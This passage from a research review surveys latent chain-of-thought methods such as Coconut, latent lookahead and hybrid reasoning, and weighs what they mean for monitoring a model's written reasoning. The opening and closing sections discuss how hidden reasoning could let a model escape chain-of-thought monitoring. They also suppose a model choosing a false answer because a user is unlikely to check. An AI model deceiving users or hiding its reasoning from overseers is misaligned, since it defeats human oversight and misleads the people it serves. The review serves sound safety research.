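Monitoring a chain of thought for harmful plans works only if the model has to write down the reasoning that matters. Xu and colleagues argue that the limit on search depth provides a safety margin, because a model that can't search more than a few steps internally has to write out any more complicated reasoning.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) independently supports this argument when the reasoning is long enough. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input. Starting from this fact, the researchers prove that on certain tasks no transformer, however it is trained, can stay accurate on long enough inputs without the content of its chain of thought. One such task is to combine a long sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Small transformers trained without a chain failed as the sequence grew, and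 those with more layers stayed accurate on longer sequences. When the researchers erased the chains of open reasoning models on two sets of competition-level mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

The theorem does not give the length at which a particular model will fail, though. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates a limit for specific models, measured as the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through something readable, such as written text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that a version of this measure closely follows the number of layers in most open models and has grown slowly in recent years.

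These architectural limits are reassuring, but they leave networks room to learn much deeper search. Eight layers could support 33 steps of search according to Ma and Sojoudi's construction, yet Xu and colleagues' eight-layer transformer learned only three. Much of the safety margin therefore depends on training continuing to miss solutions that the network could carry out. Training with easier examples or gradually removing written steps can already close part of that gap.

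A harmful decision may also need very little search. A model might need only two steps to choose a false answer because the user seems unlikely to check it, and current models can manage two steps. Even when a model needs its chain of thought, the chain may not be honest or readable. The theorems of He and colleagues apply equally to a chain that no human could understand.

The argument for monitoring a model's written reasoning is therefore strongest for long, unfamiliar problems, and it depends on the model carrying its intermediate results forward as text. A model with a latent chain of thought would not need to, because it could do more serial computation without writing anything down.

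## Training language models to look ahead in hidden states

Several methods train language models to use a latent chain of thought. A hidden state doesn't have to represent just one word, so their developers hope it can represent several possible continuations at once.

### Replacing written steps with latent ones

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the best-known method, Coconut (chain of continuous thought). In each latent step, Coconut skips the choice of a token and uses the last hidden state as the next input:

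eₜ₊₁ = hₜ,

where hₜ is the final-layer hidden state at position t and eₜ₊₁ is the input at the next position.

Hao and colleagues also created a test called ProsQA, in which a set of invented facts describes a graph. For example, if Rex is a dax, every dax is a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket, is Rex a blicket or a gorple? The solver has to find the chain of categories that leads from Rex to one of the two candidates, but many chains lead to neither.

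Training starts with the full written chain of reasoning. Each later stage replaces one more written step with a latent step, starting from the first, until the model writes only the answer. The loss covers only the remaining text, so a latent step has to help predict what follows but doesn't have to encode the written step it replaced. Because each latent step depends on the one before, training with n of them takes n + 1 successive forward passes, whereas ordinary training processes a whole text in one.

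With this method, GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) scored 97.0% on ProsQA, compared with 77.5% when trained to write out its reasoning and 76.7% when trained to answer directly. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it scored 34.1% with latent steps, which was lower than with written reasoning (42.9%) but higher than with direct answers (16.5%).

Hao and colleagues also made the model return to writing after only a few latent steps, to see which concepts it was likely to write next. They concluded that it was doing something like breadth-first search. However, any language model spreads probability over several next words, even without exploring where each one leads.

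### Several nodes in one vector

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that latent steps can carry out this search in principle. In their task, the prompt lists a graph's one-way edges, a starting node and two candidates, and the model has to name the candidate that the start leads to. They constructed weights for a two-layer transformer whose latent state after i steps is

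tᵢ = (1/√|Vᵢ|) Σ uᵥ,

where Vᵢ is the set of nodes reachable within i steps, the sum runs over the nodes v in that set, and uᵥ is the vector for node v. These vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so they can be added together without becoming confused.

Suppose edges lead from A to B, from A to C and from C to D. The question is whether A leads to D or to E, a node with no edges. These are the amounts of each node's vector in the latent state:

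| Latent steps | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

At each step, the network attends to every edge that begins at a node already in the state and adds the nodes those edges lead to. After two steps the state contains D but not E, so the answer is D. A model that reasons in writing has to name either B or C first, and if it names B it reaches a dead end.

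This requires at most as many latent steps as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two of its nodes. The best known result for written reasoning in a fixed-depth transformer uses on the order of n² steps for a graph of n nodes. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many, so the true advantage of latent reasoning may be smaller.

The vector in the construction holds a set of nodes, not the routes between them, although researchers call it a superposition of paths. It would be the same if the edge to D came from B instead of C. The vector therefore shows whether A leads to D, but not which edge to take from A. To choose a first move, a network would need further computation, such as a search backwards from D.

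Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with latent steps, which did better on the task than a 12-layer network that wrote out its reasoning. The smaller network's latent states held several nodes at once, although the training data contained only the best path. A follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), studies how training produces such states.

### Removing the latent steps

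If a model uses its latent steps to search, it should do worse without them. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested this on pretrained models that they had fine-tuned with Coconut and on small networks that they had trained from scratch:

| Model | Training | ProsQA accuracy with latent steps | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
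| SmolLM2-1.7B | fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers | from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 8 layers | from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers | from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models did not need the latent steps. When the researchers read GPT-2's latent states as probabilities over the concepts in the puzzle, the final answer dominated from the first step. The model seems to have found the answer while reading the question and then kept it through the latent steps.

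In the two-layer network, the correct next node had the highest probability at the intermediate steps, but its wrong neighbours still had substantial probability. This is the best evidence so far that a trained model holds alternatives in its latent steps and depends on those steps for its answer. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Guessing between the two candidates would score 50%, so a score of 13.8% suggests that the network often output neither when its usual steps were missing. The network's task was also simpler than the original, with a vocabulary of 40 symbols instead of English sentences.

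Two other studies confirm the result for fine-tuned models. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) cut the latent steps short and found that models rarely needed any of them on ProsQA. They then trained models that could answer directly, after written steps, or after latent steps. On ProsQA, the models scored within 0.4 percentage points of their latent-reasoning results when they answered directly. Most of Coconut's advantage over a model trained only on answers therefore seems to come from training on written steps rather than from extra computation when it answers.

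Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, kept the latent steps but corrupted them with random noise more than 100 times as large as the hidden state. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained with Coconut, scored 99.4% on ProsQA with and without the noise. In a model trained on written reasoning chains, corrupting a reasoning token in the same way reduced accuracy from 90.6% to 0.4%.

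None of this shows how the fine-tuned models solve ProsQA. Cui and colleagues suspect that the models exploit superficial cues in the text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe leave open the possibility that the models search the graph as they read the prompt. Xu and colleagues' star-graph experiments make this plausible, because gradually removing written steps, as Coconut does, sometimes let a small transformer search deeper in one forward pass.

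### Why mixtures collapse

The difference between the two groups of models may come from pretraining, which rewards a model for settling on one next word. Soft Thinking, a method that requires no training, shows the problem. It gives the model a weighted average of word vectors,

e = Σ pₖeₖ,

where pₖ is the probability the model gave to token k and eₖ is that token's vector. If the model is 60% confident in "left" and 40% in "right", its next input is a blend of the two in those proportions.

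Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran Soft Thinking on QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason in writing, and compared the hidden states produced by each blend with those produced by its most probable token alone. The two were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). One reason is that the blends were, on average, close to a single token. Their average entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, was 0.18, about what a 96–4 split between two tokens would give. The less certain blends mostly mixed punctuation or small connecting words rather than different ways to solve the problem.

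To test more even blends, the researchers gave Pythia-1B equal mixtures of random tokens. The uncertainty fell sharply in the last layers of the trained model but stayed high in a copy with random weights, and the fall became steeper during pretraining. Pretraining doesn't fully explain this, though, because small networks that first learned to write the reasoning and then switched to latent steps still held several nodes at once.

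The size of the hidden state also matters. Among networks with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and 768 numbers per hidden state scored 96.0%, while one with 12 layers and 320 numbers scored 72.4% with latent steps and 70.0% without them. No network with 64 or fewer numbers per hidden state scored above 68.3%, however many layers it had. This fits Zhu and colleagues' construction, which reserves three parts of the hidden state for token vectors at right angles to one another. With 40 symbols, those parts alone would take up 120 numbers.

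### Arithmetic in latent steps

Models rely more on their latent steps for arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that models trained only for latent reasoning needed at least some of these steps on GSM8K problems, and that the contents were often readable. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers converted the latent states into tokens, the most probable token was 30 at one step, 40 at a later one and 70, the total, at the last.

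For correctly answered problems, researchers could find a complete valid solution in the latent states 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, if they also allowed numbers from the question. Solutions to unrelated problems appeared only 2% to 8% of the time. They also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the matching intermediate result changed as it should. For a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut, they could verify a full chain in 67% of correct answers even when every step had to pass three such checks. The model therefore seems to do the same calculations it would otherwise have written out.

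This is sequential calculation, which doesn't require the model to compare alternatives. Cui and colleagues looked for alternatives by letting GPT-2 take a few latent steps on a maths problem and then write the rest 100 times with random sampling. They used a version of Coconut that continues training on the earlier stages, a change that had raised accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%. After one latent step, the model wrote an average of 18.8 different next steps, compared with 3.7 after one written step. The average was 20.4 after two latent steps and 15.8 after five.

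A breadth-first search should keep adding options, so Cui and colleagues conclude that the model prunes some of them. A vague hidden state could produce the same variety without representing any alternative properly. After one latent step, at least one of the 100 answers was correct for 82% of problems, compared with 62% after a written step. But the most common answer was correct for 44% of problems in both cases. More varied answers are more likely to include the right one by luck, so these figures are not evidence that the model can recognise the better route.

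Cui and colleagues also propose that stricter training of latent steps makes a model depend on them more but reduces the variety of answers it produces. CoLaR trains each latent state to match an average of several written tokens. When a Llama model was trained this way, adding noise to its latent steps reduced its ProsQA score from 98.2% to 60.9%. GPT-2 produced an average of 3.2 different final answers with CoLaR, compared with 15.8 with the improved Coconut. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where CoLaR's average was 7.6, higher than that of one of the methods with looser training.

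*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) describes a different trade-off, between exploring options and calculating precisely. When a model writes "30", it discards any small error in the hidden state that produced the number, and the next step starts from exactly 30. A latent step passes the error on, so errors can build up as they do in the robot planners' rollouts.

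Zou and colleagues take Coconut's 97.0% on ProsQA as evidence that keeping several options open helps it explore. They found that the most probable token in its latent states had a probability below 0.6, which they interpret as a sign that several paths were still open. But if fine-tuned models answer just as well without their latent steps, neither the score nor the uncertainty shows that exploration produced the answer. Latent reasoning also does not always lose precision. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 scored 42.2% on maths problems with CODI, a method that aligns the final latent state with that of a model reasoning in writing, slightly above the 41.6% for written reasoning.

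### Latent lookahead

Coconut trains latent steps only through their effect on later text. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) train each latent step to predict a specific future token. They illustrate this with a small Sudoku in which the first empty cell could hold 1 or 3. A later cell can only hold 3, so the first must hold 1. A model that fills the first cell without considering the later one has to guess.

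In their method, called latent lookahead, the model pauses before writing a token and feeds its hidden state back τ times. This produces latent states z₁ to z_τ. Training requires z₁ to predict the next token, z₂ the one after that, and so on, by adding this term to the usual loss:

−Σⱼ₌₁^τ log P(xᵢ₊ⱼ | x₁, …, xᵢ, z₁, …, z_τ),

where the model computes the probability of token xᵢ₊ⱼ from zⱼ. The latent states can attend to one another in both directions, so information about the later cell can revise the prediction for the first. The model then writes only the next token.

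Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch and compared this method with ordinary training and with pause tokens, which give the model the same number of extra positions but no feedback of hidden states:

| Task | Latent lookahead | Pause tokens | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 93.5% | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 35.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| ProsQA | 91.8% | 82.5% | 80.5% |
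| 7×7 maze | 21.5% | 19.5% | 18.5% |

The improvement is large on Sudoku and ProsQA but small on mazes. The maze test set had only 200 examples, so three percentage points amount to six mazes.

An ordinary 32-layer transformer scored 80.0% on the small Sudoku puzzles, while the two-layer network scored 89% with 15 passes, using about the same computation, so extra depth alone doesn't explain the results. When the researchers prevented earlier latent states from attending to later ones, performance fell. This suggests that predictions about later cells help determine the first one, as backward planning requires.

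Latent states slow the model down because they have to be computed one after another. The 9×9 puzzles, with 70 latent states, need 70 successive passes before the model writes its first token, and training needs these passes too. If the model pauses at several places in a text, training can process all the pauses in parallel because latent states from different pauses cannot attend to one another. The number of successive passes therefore depends on τ, not on the number of pauses.

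Two related methods also try to overcome the short-sightedness of next-token training. Multi-token prediction adds output heads that predict several future tokens from one hidden state. Looped-layer transformers run the same layers repeatedly to refine the hidden states. They differ from latent lookahead and Coconut in what they require the network to compute:

| Method | What training requires | Extra computation before writing |
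|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | One hidden state must predict several coming tokens | None in the standard version, which discards the extra heads |
| Looped layers | The state after the last loop must give the right output | One run through the repeated layers per loop |
| Coconut | Latent steps must help predict the text after them | One forward pass per latent step |
| Latent lookahead | Each latent step must predict a particular coming token | One forward pass per latent step |

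Multi-token prediction encourages a network to work out later tokens early, which helps on star graphs, but it provides no extra time to do so. Looping adds time, but the network does not have to use it to work out future tokens. Noci and colleagues compared both approaches with their own method, latent lookahead, on Sudoku. For looping, they used a version of latent lookahead that supervised only the last latent state. Both approaches improved on ordinary training, but latent lookahead did better. Multi-token prediction stopped improving as they added future tokens, while latent lookahead kept improving with more latent steps.

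Latent lookahead is trained to predict only the continuation in the training data. MuZero's dynamics function takes an action as input, so MuZero can predict what would follow from a move it may not play. A latent lookahead model has no equivalent way to test what would go wrong if it put a 3 in the first cell. Some of its latent states fall between two digits, which shows that the model is uncertain about a cell but not that it has worked out the consequences of each digit.

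### Larger models and general reasoning

The gains from latent lookahead have not yet carried over to pretrained models. When Noci and colleagues used it to fine-tune the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the model scored 39.0% on GSM8K with four latent steps and 37.9% with six, compared with 38.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 improved from 46.3% to at most 47.0% on GSM8K and did not improve on Sudoku. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be due to chance.

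*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that no earlier latent method matched written reasoning on maths in models above 1 billion parameters, and that the gap widened with model size. Its own method, LOTUS, matches written reasoning on GSM8K in a model with 3 billion parameters. LOTUS refines a block of latent states in parallel by looping the layers, and trains each state to predict a token of the written solution. This shortens the reasoning phase by a factor of 2.5, or 6.9 when the written solutions are in full sentences.

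Good results on GSM8K may not extend to other problems. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested LOTUS in GPT-2. LOTUS scored higher than written reasoning on GSM8K (49.6% against 47.5%) but lower on SVAMP, another set of simple word problems (44.9% against 50.8%). In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, none of the tested methods that compress reasoning into six latent states scored above 27.6% on GSM8K, compared with 55.3% for written reasoning.

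Kim and colleagues' method learns from several correct solutions to each problem and samples a new sequence of latent states for each attempt, rather than trying to hold every route in one hidden state. With 512 attempts per problem, GPT-2 solved 43.4% of a set of harder maths problems at least once, about the same as with written reasoning. On the first attempt it solved only 1.5%, compared with 2.8% using written reasoning. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning several solutions. Across three sets of harder problems, reusing one latent sequence for every attempt reduced the share solved within 512 attempts only from 39.8% to 38.5%.

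The most successful test on general reasoning combines latent and written steps. In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to switch between the two, using text for tool calls and key steps. A small adapter converts each hidden state into the next input, and training moves this input closer to the vector of the word it replaces. The researchers tested the models on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine and web search.

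On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 61.2% with plain Coconut training, 83.8% with training on text and 84.2% with hybrid training. Reinforcement learning raised the hybrid model's score to 88.2%, compared with 87.4% for a text model trained the same way. The difference was larger on WebWalker, a web-browsing test, where the hybrid model scored 49.5% and the best comparable text model scored 40.5%. The hybrid model also needed up to 54% fewer generation steps than the text models.

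The hybrid model uses its latent steps. When the researchers replaced them with latent steps from a different problem, its MATH500 score fell from 88.2% to 48.6%. Replacing each latent vector with that of the nearest word lowered the score only to 87.2%, so whatever the latent vectors contain beyond a single word adds about one percentage point on this test. The model appears to reason in a compact sequence of words rather than explore several continuations in each hidden state. That makes its hidden reasoning easier to monitor, since someone could read most of what matters by looking up the nearest words.
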